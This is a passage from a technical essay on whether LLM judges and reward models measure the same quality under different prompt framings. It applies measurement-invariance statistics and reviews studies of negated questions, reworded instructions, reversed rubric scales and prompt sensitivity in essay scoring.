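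$$D_1 - D_2 = 0.6\,(q_1 - q_2) + 0.8\,(z_1 - z_2)$$

which is negative whenever the better response is less polite by more than three quarters of its lead in quality. The correct answer leads the "60 days" answer by 3 in quality and trails it by 4 in politeness. That makes 1.8 − 3.2 = −1.4, and the wrong answer wins.

D is also hard to detect. Suppose that across a large set of responses q and z are unrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A and D then have the same mean, 5, and the same variance, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Only their correlation, 0.6, reveals that D differs from A. If polite responses are usually the accurate ones, the difference is harder to see even there. When q and z have a correlation of 0.9, the correlation between A and D rises to 0.97. Meredith suspects that biased tests generally arise this way, from differences in some further trait that the test's makers never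 meant to measure.

### Why a pass mark needs equal noise

Strict invariance matters when a single response is near a cut-off, because errors average out only over many responses. Suppose two framings have the same intercept and loading and normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 0.5 under the first and 1 under the second. A response with an expected score of 5.5 then has a 16% chance of passing a cut-off of 6 under the first framing and a 31% chance under the second. A response with an expected score of 6.5 fails at the same rates.

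Meredith argues that if scores are noisier for one group of job applicants, equally qualified people have different chances of selection, so he calls strict invariance "essential" for the practical user of a test. His treatment of yes-or-no items leads to the same requirement, because he models a "yes" as an underlying score that has crossed a threshold. A change in the noise alone then changes how often a response of a given quality gets a "yes".

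Judges have an advantage over job tests because they are easier to rerun. Averaging four independent runs halves the standard deviation of rerun noise, which would bring the second framing level with the first.

A developer who sees a 9 also has to infer the quality from the score. Sočan, in *Beyond Scalar Invariance* (2026), shows that scalar invariance alone does not make this inference equally good in two groups. The groups must also have the same average quality and the same reliability (the share of the variance in total scores that comes from the quality). A high score from a noisy test is partly luck, so the best estimate of the quality lies closer to the group's average than the score does. If a response scores 2 points above average and the loading is 1, its expected quality is 1.8 above average when reliability is 0.9, but only 1.2 above when it is 0.6.

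If a team scores the same responses under both framings, average quality is the same for both, and strict invariance then implies equal reliability. If the team instead scores last year's responses with the old prompt and this year's with the new one, average quality and reliability may both differ, even under strict invariance.

### How researchers test the levels

The usual tool is *confirmatory factor analysis*. The researcher states in advance which scores reflect which quality, and software finds the intercepts, loadings and error variances that best reproduce the observed means, variances and covariances. The researcher then refits the model with loadings constrained to be equal across groups, then adds equal intercepts, then equal error variances. A chi-square statistic measures the remaining misfit. It cannot fall as constraints are added, so the researcher tests at each step whether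 it rises by more than chance would explain.

Meredith's example uses twelve cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men, all about 53 years old. Three shared abilities accounted for most of the pattern. Forcing the error variances to be equal for both sexes raised chi-square by 8.04 for two constraints, a rise that chance would produce about 2% of the time. Also requiring every difference in average scores to come from the three abilities raised chi-square by another 47.78 for eight constraints, far more than chance would explain. On some tests, therefore, the sexes differed by more than the shared abilities could explain. Meredith attributes the gap on the general-information test to the men's longer education.

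Chi-square grows roughly in proportion to the number of cases. A significant rise is therefore informative with 157 people, but a judge can score ten thousand responses in an afternoon, and with that many even trivial differences become significant. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) describes the common solution, which Fang Fang Chen proposed in 2007 and which uses two indices of fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which all the scores are unrelated, with 1 as the best value, and the RMSEA measures misfit per degree of freedom. Researchers accept a constraint if the CFI changes by no more than 0.01 and the RMSEA by no more than 0.015. Neither index shows how many responses would cross a pass mark, so a team with a pass mark should count those as well.

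In Meredith's example, nobody belonged to both groups. Hirschfeld and von Brachel, in a tutorial on the multi-group method, point out that a difference in averages may then come from the construct or from the way the construct produces scores. A judge, however, can score the same responses under every framing. With such *crossed* data, the difference can't come from the construct, because rewording the instruction doesn't change how accurate a response is.

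Because the data are crossed, the analysis should hold the mean and variance of response quality constant across framings. With separate groups, the researcher has to let both differ. The model can then fit the one-point loss on every criterion in framing B as lower average quality, and the halving of every loading in C as less variation in quality. B and C could therefore both pass a standard multi-group test of scalar invariance against A. Holding the mean and variance constant makes both differences visible.

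The appropriate model is the repeated-measures one that psychologists use when the same people take a test twice. It has one factor for each framing. It lets the errors on a given criterion correlate across framings, since an oddity in a response may affect its score under each one. It also lets the factors correlate, which a model of separate groups does not. With the noise removed, A correlates perfectly with B and with C. Its correlation with D is 0.6 if politeness and accuracy are unrelated in the data. The correlation between factors is the most informative number in the analysis for judging whether two framings measure the same construct.

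*Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems* (2026), a University of Washington dissertation, applies the idea on a large scale, with prompt configurations as the groups. It covers five open-weight models under 6,005 configurations and finds that scores depend strongly on the prompt. Those models were answering test questions, so a new prompt could change both the difficulty of a task and the model's capability, and the analysis had to allow for both. Judging is simpler in one respect, because the prompt doesn't change the quality of a finished response, though it may change the judge's skill. A prompt that asks for step-by-step checking might raise the loading or lower the noise, and the scores would then fail an invariance test because they measured quality better.

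### What one score per framing leaves open

A team often has only one score for each response under each framing. With two framings, that gives five statistics: two means, two variances and one covariance. Even with the mean of q fixed at 0 and its variance at 1, the model has six unknowns: two intercepts, two loadings and two error variances.

Many combinations of loadings and noise therefore fit equally well. Suppose both framings give scores with a variance of 1.5, and their covariance is 0.9. Both loadings could be 0.95, with equal noise, or the first could be 1.2 and the second 0.75, with almost all the noise in the second framing. The framings reach the metric level only under the first solution, and collecting more responses would not show which solution is correct.

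Adding framings helps only to a limited extent. With three framings, there are nine facts and nine unknowns, so the model can be solved but not tested. With four, there are fourteen facts and twelve unknowns, so a test is possible, but framings A to D, with a little ordinary noise added, would pass it. Politeness affects only D, so if it is unrelated to quality, a one-quality model can treat it as error specific to D. The output would describe D as a noisy measure of accuracy with a loading of 0.6, even though most of D's variance comes from politeness.

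Rerunning the reward model partly separates random noise from other influences on the score, such as politeness. Averaging over runs shrinks the noise but not the effect of politeness, which is a property of the response. If some leftover variation doesn't shrink, the framing also responds to something other than the intended construct, but reruns can't identify what it is.

For a proper test, the team needs several criteria that should all reflect the quality, each scored under every framing. Three criteria under two framings yield 27 observed means, variances and covariances. The repeated-measures model estimates 22 parameters, which leaves five degrees of freedom to test even the configural level. The judge should score each criterion in a separate call, because verdicts can shift with the other criteria in the prompt. With 500 responses and two runs per criterion and framing, this takes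 6,000 calls. The responses should include some that are polite but wrong and some that are curt but right, or D will pass again. Because verdicts on a 1-to-5 or yes/no scale are ordered categories, a model designed for them, such as the graded response model, often fits better than a linear one.

### High consistency can hide a failed structure

A tempting shortcut is to check that the criteria agree with one another. The usual statistic is Cronbach's α, which depends on the number of scores k and their average correlation r̄:

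$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

Values of α above 0.8 usually count as good. A judge could give twenty scores, ten that track accuracy and ten that track politeness, with correlations of 0.6 within each set and zero between the sets. The average correlation over all pairs would be 0.28, which gives α = 0.89. A high α can therefore occur even when the scores measure two unrelated qualities.

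Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about language models' habits, such as needless refusals and unrequested disclaimers, and gave each one to 25 models 30 times. Contreras kept 100 items in five groups. Every group had an α of at least 0.930, and the pattern of loadings was nearly identical in the two halves of the runs. Researchers usually want a CFI of at least 0.90, but a factor model in which each item reflected only its own factor reached 0.528, and a looser one that let items reflect several factors reached 0.646.

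Contreras notes that poor fit is common for broad personality questionnaires and relies on the replication instead. But both halves came from the same 25 models, so the replication shows that the pattern is repeatable, not that the items measure what their labels suggest. When 151 people rated samples of the models' behaviour, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated with those ratings at only 0.09 on average. The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity.

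*Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) directly compares loadings from a human sample with those from GPT-4, which was given a standard personality questionnaire 100 times. In the human sample, the item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so that trait accounted for 36% of the variance in answers. For GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, which corresponds to about 6% of the variance, and the item was almost as closely tied to neuroticism. The researchers had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied.

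Their comparison treats 100 runs of one model as if they were 100 people, a weakness they partly concede. Differences between reruns may be little more than sampling noise, which shouldn't be expected to reflect personality. They also explain why similar averages would not have made the test valid. Some items describe a trait and others its opposite, so a model that always picks the same option scores near the middle of the scale, where human averages also lie.

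In both studies the models answered questions about themselves rather than judging anyone's work, so the figures don't carry over to judges. But the same statistical mistake is possible with judges, because an excellent α under every framing doesn't show that a rubric with twenty criteria measures one quality, or that it measures the same quality each time.

### Is invariance necessary?

Researchers dispute whether a comparison needs invariance at all, most heatedly those who compare attitudes between countries. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance*, argue that tests often fail because the response scale has a top and a bottom. In a country with a very high average, answers cluster near the top and have little room to vary. This weakens the correlations between items, and the test fails even if everyone understood the questions the same way. Welzel and colleagues add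 that such failures do little harm, since their index of values still relates to other variables as theory predicts.

In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) reply that they see no good theoretical case for treating values as a *formative* construct, which the items add up to, instead of a *reflective* one, which causes the answers. They add that factor models for ordered categories already deal with scales that have end points, and that checking an index against other variables presupposes the comparability the check is supposed to establish. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) support the last point with simulations and earlier research, arguing that results can match the expected relationships and still be systematically biased. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert maintain their position in a rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*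 (2023), and present a mathematical proof of the arithmetic.

Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke, whose 2023 critique Bratt discusses, reject the requirement more generally. If invariance fails, the gap between two groups varies from item to item, but it still has an average, just as a drug has an average effect even when it helps some patients more than others. For a fixed questionnaire, that average has a clear meaning. Discarding the items that violate invariance may only change what the questionnaire measures. They still consider invariance tests useful for exploring data.

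Almost the same arithmetic applies to judges. Suppose a lenient prompt adds 3 points to every score on a scale that stops at 10. Answers that used to get 4, 6, 8 and 10 now get 7, 9, 10 and 10. The bottom two are still 2 points apart but the top two are tied, so the loadings appear to differ although only the strictness changed. A failed invariance test therefore doesn't prove that the judge has started measuring something else, and a team should first check whether scores are crowded at the ends of the scale. The failure still matters, because best-of-N selection can no longer distinguish the answers that used to get 8 and 10.

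The formative option is easier to defend here than Meuleman and colleagues think it is for values. In Bratt's example of alcohol consumption, the total number of units is meaningful even if beer drinkers don't drink wine. Many rubrics are checklists of this kind. An answer earns one point each for the return period, the exclusions and the address, and these points need not correlate. A poorly fitting factor model therefore doesn't count against such a rubric. The team can compare each point and the total directly between framings because the data are crossed.

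Non-invariance matters less for averages than for single scores. Using European Social Survey data from 546,954 respondents in 39 countries, Bratt found that simple country averages of trust were practically indistinguishable from scores that allowed for non-invariance, although the simple averages can make the results look too precise. Random error also cancels when a leaderboard averages thousands of verdicts, but a difference in severity does not, so framing B's average stays one point below framing A's however many responses are scored. This shift is harmless if every model on the leaderboard faces the same prompt, and it drops out of some kinds of reinforcement learning, but if the framing changes between years, this year's average can't be compared directly with last year's.

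Robitzsch and Lüdtke's average gap is likewise useful for a fixed rubric and a large set of responses, but it gives less protection to any single response. If a new framing moves a point from the criterion on the number of days to the one on exclusions, the overall average may stay the same while individual responses score higher or lower depending on which criterion they do well on.

The argument about outside checks matters most for judges, because researchers so often validate them by their agreement with human preferences. Meuleman and colleagues are right on this point, and Welzel and colleagues' reassurance fails, because very different rubrics predicted those preferences about equally well in Roy and colleagues' audit.

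Evaluators of judges can also avoid the dispute by editing the responses being scored, as Chen and colleagues did with scientific sentences. Survey researchers can't do the equivalent, which would be to raise a respondent's trust in parliament by a known amount and ask again. Rewriting the curt headphones answer warmly, while keeping the 30 days, should not change its score under A, B or C, but under D it adds 0.8 points for each step of politeness.

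## Negated questions, reversed scales and paraphrased rubrics

Wording is the easiest part of a framing to vary on its own. A team can negate a question, reverse a rubric's scale or change a few phrases while keeping the language, the judge and the response the same. The scores should then either stay the same or change predictably.

### Asking for a quality and for its opposite

A judge that answers "yes" to "Is this answer truthful?" should answer "no" when asked whether the answer is untruthful. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, put such pairs of questions to 14 judges. They call the positive question P and the negative one ¬P. The judges assessed about 1,000 answers for truthfulness, 1,000 texts for toxicity and 1,000 sentences for grammar. They also assessed whether 300 responses gave usable help with a prohibited goal. Each judge reasoned step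 by step before answering yes or no. *Inconsistency* is the share of pairs in which a judge gave the same answer to both questions.

The judges' average inconsistency over the four tasks ranged from 5.69% for GPT-5-mini to 66.29% for Llama 3.2 1B. Larger models were usually more consistent, but Qwen 2.5 14B gave contradictory verdicts on 70.9% of the toxicity pairs, compared with 4.3% of the grammar pairs. When Hwang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini three times on identical prompts, its verdicts disagreed only 0.8% of the time, so noise explains little of its inconsistency. They did not measure noise for the other judges.

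A consistent judge gives exactly one "yes" per pair, so its yes-rate is 50% whatever the responses are like. A judge's lean is the distance of its yes-rate from 50%, which equals half the difference between its shares of double yeses and double noes. The last two columns below apply this rule to the published figures. They pool all items, while the average gives each task equal weight, so the columns do not add up exactly.

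| Judge | Average inconsistency | Lean (points) | Both "yes" | Both "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.3% | +0.2 | 32% | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.5% | −18.2 | 11% | 48% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9% | +2.4 | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | −0.6 | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5 | 5.8% | −1.4 | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.7% | −0.8 | 1.9% | 3.6% |

Even a lean of one or two points determines the direction of most contradictions. Llama 3.3 70B answers "yes" to both versions of the question in about four in five of its contradictions, and GPT-5 answers "no" to both in about four in five of its own. All four Llama models lean towards "yes" and all four OpenAI models towards "no", while the Qwen models vary.

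For these larger judges, the result is mainly evidence that the framings differ in strictness. A judge that leans towards "yes" is lenient when asked whether the headphones answer is accurate and severe when asked whether it contains errors. The two framings then fail scalar invariance even if quality affects scores equally under both.

A judge's written reasons do not help decide which of its verdicts to trust. GPT-5 judged a response to a request for a plan to steal from a charity. It answered "no" when asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, on the grounds that the description was too vague. It also answered "no" when asked whether the response avoided concrete guidance, on the grounds that the description named a specific tactic. The response was probably close to the boundary, where a slight bias toward one answer can decide the verdict.

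### Separating yes-saying from judgment

A simple model splits the two yes-rates into a tendency to say "yes" and a judgment of the response. Write y for the probability of a "yes". Its log-odds are ln(y/(1 − y)), which is 0 at 50% and grows as "yes" becomes more likely. Let a be the tendency to say "yes" and t the strength of the judgment that P is true:

$$\ln\frac{y_P}{1-y_P}=a+t \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{y_{\neg P}}{1-y_{\neg P}}=a-t$$

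Suppose a judge says "yes" to "Is this answer accurate?" 80% of the time and to "Is this answer inaccurate?" 40% of the time. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41. Half their sum is the judge's tendency to say "yes", a = 0.49, and half their difference is its view of the answer, t = 0.90. Without yes-saying, the judge would call the answer accurate 71% of the time, compared with 80% based on the positive question alone and 60% based on the negative question alone. If the judge had no view of the answer, it would still say "yes" to either question 62% of the time.

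The model assumes that yes-saying is equally strong under both questions and that negation reverses the judgment without weakening it. Two yes-rates aren't enough to test these assumptions, because a model with two unknowns can always fit two rates exactly. The same rates could reflect a change of scale rather than strictness, if the judge has no yes-saying and the strength of its judgment falls from 1.39 under the first question to 0.41 under the negated one.

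A second answer can separate the two explanations. If it is as clearly inaccurate as the first is accurate, they predict different yes-rates for it:

| Explanation | "Is it accurate?" | "Is it inaccurate?" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-saying | 40% | 80% |
| Weaker judgment after negation | 20% | 60% |

The rates should come from responses of similar quality, because the log-odds of an average differ from the average of the log-odds. With more than two wordings, a researcher can treat each one as a test item with its own difficulty.

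Yes-saying is also hard to detect when the cases are obvious. With a still at 0.49 but t raised to 4, the yes-rates are 99% and 3%, which looks almost perfectly consistent. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) fitted a closely related model to ten frontier models' answers to moral dilemmas and found that paired answers agreed where a model strongly favored one answer and conflicted where it was nearly undecided. An inconsistency rate therefore depends on both the judge and how many borderline cases the dataset contains.

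Huang also shows that answering "yes" combines choosing a particular word, affirming something and, often, picking the option printed first. Huang varied these separately, partly by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and measured each effect on a scale from −1 to 1. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, the combined effect was −0.91, away from "yes", with −0.70 from the word and −0.21 from its position. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise links models' lean towards "no" more to the form of the answer than to its content.

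GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed almost no pull in the ordinary test (−0.08), but with neutral labels it showed a pull of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. In a yes-or-no question, the word "yes" always goes with the affirmative verdict, so a pull towards one can cancel a pull away from the other. This may do little harm while the format stays fixed, but a team that checked its judge with flipped questions and then switched to the labels A and B could introduce a bias that the check missed. The models in this experiment gave moral verdicts rather than scoring responses, so the pulls may differ in size for judges.

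The same problem occurs in surveys of people, who tend to agree with whatever a question asserts. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for this effect. Questionnaires often mix items about a trait with items about its opposite so that the tendency cancels in the total. Averaging the log-odds for P with the reversed log-odds for ¬P removes the acquiescence term *a* in the same way.

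Braun tested five models on questions about legal texts and concluded that in English they lean towards answering "no", whether that means agreement or disagreement. That conclusion depends on the baseline, which was how often a model picked the second of two options in a neutral question, whereas a "no" to "Do you disagree?" stands for the first option. If we instead pair the English counts for "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", as Hwang and colleagues pair theirs, four of the models said "yes" 60% to 65% of the time and GPT-4o 49%. Both Llama models were among the four, so the directions match those Hwang and colleagues found.

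### When a judge misses the negation

A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would contradict itself on half of all pairs, so inconsistency far above 50% means that something is making the two answers match. One possibility is that the judge misses the negation and answers the positive question twice. Another is that it gives the same word in nearly every case. These produce different patterns of answers, as this grammar example shows. Each cell gives the answers to "Is it correct?" and "Is it incorrect?".

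| Judge | Correct sentence | Incorrect sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Follows both questions | yes, no | no, yes |
| Misses the negation | yes, yes | no, no |
| Always says "no" | no, no | no, no |

The last two judges are both inconsistent on every pair. Qwen 2.5 3B resembles the habitual naysayer. Its double noes outnumber its double yeses by about four to one, and Hwang and colleagues noticed the same default when they read its outputs. Llama 3.2 1B is more likely to be missing the negation. It contradicted itself on 91.55% of the grammar pairs, and its double yeses and double noes were about equally common over all tasks. These totals don't rule out habitual answering, though, since the model could habitually say "yes" on one task and "no" on another.

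If the judge misses the negation in ¬P, it answers a different question, so the construct changes. After the team reverses the answers, bad sentences score higher than good ones. A missed negation also makes the yes-saying formula misleading. If the judge says "yes" 80% of the time to both questions about a good sentence, the formula gives a = 1.39 and t = 0, which looks like pure yes-saying. For an equally bad sentence, with a yes-rate of 20% for both questions, it gives a = −1.39. A real tendency to say "yes" would not change sign with the quality of the sentence, so a team should estimate separate values of a for good and bad responses.

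The wording of the questions may be partly to blame. For toxicity and grammar, Hwang and colleagues put the negation inside a word ("non-toxic", "incorrect"), but for truthfulness they asked, in effect, "Is the answer not truthful?" *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) notes that "Is it not correct that...?" can sound as if it expects a "yes". In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) found that a "yes" to such a question can affirm either the positive or the negated proposition, depending on the language and the model. Asking whether the answer is "untruthful" would be a better test of judgment.

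### Rewording without negation

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested milder changes, such as rewording "Is this statement factually correct?" as "Is the following statement accurate?". They had withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark, partly because one template asked whether a response contained errors. Because "yes" meant opposite things under different templates, the scoring counted a judge as inconsistent for answering them correctly. The apparent flip rate was nearly the same for every judge, which suggested that the templates were at fault.

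The rebuilt benchmark has 880 items and 25 judges, none from OpenAI. Each judge evaluated every item twice under each of two instructions. Subtracting agreement across wordings from agreement on reruns gives the drop in agreement due to rewording. The table leaves out judges whose agreement on reruns was below 90%.

| Task | Possible answers | Agreement lost through rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
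| Factuality of a statement | yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Which response is better | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Which passage is more relevant | A or B | 3.4 points |

Bellibatlu and colleagues did not count models from one developer as independent evidence, because such models often share weaknesses. On this basis, only the losses on coherence and factuality were clearly larger than 2 points, the smallest loss they considered important in practice.

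Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B, using factual items from TruthfulQA. The model changed its verdict on 4.8% of items after a plain rewording and contradicted itself on 15.5% after a negation. The prompts differed in other ways, and notably only Hwang and colleagues asked for reasoning. Still, the gap suggests that ordinary rewording matters less than one would conclude from results on negated questions.

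The large loss on coherence comes mostly from the scale. When the researchers merged scores of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Most of the changes were by a single point. The typical judge left 76% of the summaries' scores unchanged, but weighted kappa, which gives credit for near misses, was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. These results fit a change in strictness, or in how the judge divides up the scale, better than a change of construct. Distinguishing between the first two explanations would require knowing whether one instruction consistently gave higher scores.

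It is unclear what the judges measured on this task. The best one matched the human coherence score 45.2% of the time, while always answering "4" would have matched it 34.8% of the time. Bellibatlu and colleagues published all the templates, but no one independently checked that the two instructions in each of the 40 pairs call for the same judgment.

Their correction for noise has a side effect. Let p_k and q_k be the probabilities that a judge gives score k under the two instructions. Two runs under different instructions agree with probability Σp_kq_k, and two runs under the same instruction agree with probability ½(Σp_k² + Σq_k²), averaged over the instructions. Subtracting the second from the first gives

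$$-\tfrac12\sum_k (p_k-q_k)^2$$

Suppose changing the instruction raises a judge's average score by one point. If the judge always gives a 3 under the first instruction and a 4 under the second, agreement falls by 100 percentage points. A noisier judge might give 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25% under the first instruction, and 3, 4 and 5 with the same probabilities under the second. Its average also rises by one point, but agreement falls by only 12.5 percentage points.

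A small loss of agreement between reruns and rewordings can therefore mean that the judge is stable or that it is noisy. On coherence, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model agreed with itself on 100% of reruns and 66.8% of rewordings, a loss of 33.2 points. One DeepSeek-V4 model lost only 0.2 points, from 63.0% to 62.8%, although it was less consistent across wordings than the Llama model. Noise can also shrink the loss for a single judge. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent program instead of calling it directly, its agreement on reruns fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and its apparent loss from rewording fell from 20.6 to 12.4 points.

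### Renumbering the levels of a rubric

In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed only the numbers attached to a rubric's levels. If the normal rubric defines 5 as excellent and 1 as very poor, the reversed one defines 1 as excellent and 5 as very poor. Subtracting a reversed score from 6 converts it to the normal scale. After this conversion, the scores from a judge that follows the descriptions should be the same under both rubrics.

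Seven judges scored responses from five benchmarks twice with the normal rubric and once with the reversed one. The researchers subtracted the agreement between normal and reversed runs from the agreement between the two normal runs. The difference was above zero in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and above 0.02 in 30.

The repeated run changes which judges look robust. On SummEval, the set of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave consistent scores across the two directions 80.8% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 81.9% of the time. But under the normal rubric, Gemma repeated its own scores 97.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86.2%. Reversal therefore lowered Gemma's agreement by about 17 points and GPT-5.4's by about 4. The reversed rubric might simply be noisier, so the researchers also repeated it for GPT-4o-mini on part of SummEval. That judge agreed with itself on 90.2% of scores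 under the normal rubric and 86.6% under the reversed one, but only 65.0% across the two, so noise alone doesn't explain the drop.

Agreement rates don't show what kind of change this is, because at least two faults would produce a deficit. One is that a judge might be biased toward high numbers, whatever they stand for. If this bias adds h to every score, a response that deserves q gets q + h under the normal rubric. Under the reversed rubric it gets 6 − q + h, which converts back to q − h. The judge is therefore 2h stricter under the reversed rubric, and averaging the scores from the two directions cancels the bias, as it does for yes-saying.

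Alternatively, the judge might sometimes forget that the scale is reversed. If it does so for a share w of responses, the expected converted score is

$$(1-w)\,q + w\,(6-q) = 6w + (1-2w)\,q$$

If the model misses the reversal 10% of the time (w = 0.1), excellent responses average 4.6 and very poor ones 1.4. The averages show a change of scale, but the individual errors are more serious because each missed reversal turns a 5 into a 1.

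Reversing the scale changed the order of the systems on a leaderboard, which a uniform preference for high numbers would not do. On SummEval, the rank correlations between the two scale directions ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. For GPT-4o-mini on BiGGen-Bench, the correlation was only 0.29. Random noise can also reorder systems of similar quality, so these figures alone do not prove that the construct changed.

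The deficit was usually largest for coherence or relevance and smallest for factual consistency, which a judge can check against the source text. Kim and colleagues suggest that criteria with an external reference are more robust, but they note exceptions such as safety, which was among the most affected criteria even though its rules are fairly explicit.

Averaging the two directions brought scores closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, but averaging any two runs also reduces noise. Kim and colleagues compared mixing directions with averaging two normal runs and with averaging two reversed runs, and mixing did not clearly beat both in any of 20 settings. For Gemma on RewardBench, mixing was 2.8 points more accurate than two normal runs but only 0.2 points more accurate than two reversed runs, so most of the gain came from using the reversed rubric, not from errors cancelling. Trying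 both directions is still useful for checking how far scores depend on the numbering, but teams shouldn't expect the average to be more accurate than that of two ordinary runs.

### Prompts that change more than the phrasing

People who improve a prompt rarely change only its wording. In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 153 psychology essays from three British universities under each of 27 prompts. The prompts combined three levels of detail in the criteria, three amounts of information about the usual spread of marks, and three ways of reaching a mark.

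The prompt feature that explained the most variation in error depended on the model. For Gemini, the level of detail in the criteria explained 57% of the variation across 27 prompts. The method of reaching a mark explained 35% for GPT-5.4 and 32% for Claude, and information about the spread of marks explained another 24% for Claude. These estimates are rough because each rests on 27 prompts, but they don't support the idea that one prompting rule suits every judge.

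A changed score in this study could mean more than one thing. Adding a full rubric may change the construct, while telling a judge that about a quarter of essays earn a First (the top grade) should mostly change its strictness or use of the scale. For individual essays, the prompts explained at most 2.0% of the variance in marks by the researchers' measure, far less than the essays' quality did. Corsi and colleagues suggest that small shifts shared by all essays, perhaps 2 or 3 marks, add up to a noticeable error. A shared shift of this kind would be a difference in strictness.

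Shifts of that size are too small to explain the largest gaps in the study. At one university, the typical error (the root mean square difference from the human mark) was 5.84 marks for the best combination of model and prompt and 10.94 for the worst. Adding 3 marks to every essay's score would raise a typical error of 6 marks to at most 9, and only to 6.7 if the original errors averaged zero. The best and worst combinations also used different models at all three universities, so these gaps do not measure the effect of the prompt alone.

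### The greatest thing and the worst thing

Classifier reward models have no written instruction to reword, but researchers can reword the user's question. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten such models score every token (a word or fragment of text) in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary held about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. They then compared the scores with published ratings of how positive or negative words are.

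Positive words scored higher, as expected. In eight of the ten models, scores also rose more steeply among positive words than among negative ones, so going from a mildly pleasant word to a wonderful one changed the score more than going from an unpleasant word to a terrible one. Asking for the "best" thing gave similar results. When the question asked for the "worst" thing, negative words scored higher, and on average the models became more sensitive to differences among them. Only five of the ten models showed this reversal clearly.

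This is a hard case for a test of invariance because the right answer changes with the question. "Love" is a good answer to one question and a poor answer to the other, so a reward model should not give it the same score both times. The change in sensitivity may also be correct, because "traffic" and "murder" are both wrong answers when someone asks for the greatest thing ever, and there is little reason to separate them finely.

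Christian and colleagues observe that the models' scores for the "best" question are not the inverse of their scores for the "worst" question. Many tokens scored badly on both, and a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. These scores don't contradict each other, since a fragment of computer code answers neither question and an evasive reply can suit both. Although the result looks like a change of scale, changing the question also changed the quality being scored, which is how well a word answers that question, so the result doesn't establish any of the four meanings of a changed score.

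Christian and colleagues compare it with an experiment on people. When asked which of two holidays they would prefer, participants tended to choose the one with more attractive features, but when asked which they would cancel, they tended to pick the one with more drawbacks, which could be the same holiday. People seem to focus on merits when the question is positive and on faults when it is negative. The researchers suspect that asking human raters only which response is better may therefore make reward models less sensitive to differences among harmful responses, but they did not test this by training models on both kinds of question.

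A prompted reward model allows a cleaner test, because the instruction can change from "Which is better?" to "Which is worse?" while the user's question and both responses stay the same. Suppose answer A makes five useful points and five mistakes, and answer B makes two of each. A judge that gives merits a weight of 1 and faults a weight of 0.8 scores A at 1 and B at 0.4, so A is better. If "Which is worse?" swaps the weights, A scores −1 and B scores −0.4, so A is also worse. A change in strictness or scale would have kept A ahead of B. If repeated runs confirmed the reversal, the judge would be measuring a different mixture of merits and faults under each question.

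## Separating the prompt's effect from the quality of the response

Most of the wording experiments above counted how often a judge's verdict changed, and that count depends on the responses as well as the prompt. Two statistical approaches are designed to separate these influences. Item response models jointly estimate the quality of each response and how each prompt affects the scores. Generalizability theory divides the variation in scores into shares due to responses, prompts, reruns and their combinations.

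### Treating each prompt as a test item

In school testing, an item response model uses one set of answers to estimate both how able each pupil is and how hard each question is. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* applies the idea to judges, with responses in place of pupils and versions of the prompt in place of questions. It uses Samejima's graded response model of 1969, which suits ordered scores such as 1 to 5. Write q for the quality of a response and f for the version of the prompt. The probability that the score Y is at least k is

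$$P(Y \ge k \mid q) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left[-b_f\,(q-c_{fk})\right]}$$

The *threshold* c is the quality at which a response has a 50% chance of scoring k or more. The *discrimination* b sets how steeply that chance rises with quality, much like the loading in the straight-line model. Each version of the prompt has its own discrimination and thresholds, but a response's quality q is the same across all versions.

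These invented values illustrate a change in strictness and a change in scale. Each percentage is the chance of a score of 4 or more.

| Version of the prompt | b | c for a score of 4 | Response with q = 0 | Response with q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.5 | 27% | 73% |
| Stricter | 2 | 1.0 | 12% | 50% |
| Less discriminating | 1 | 0.5 | 38% | 62% |

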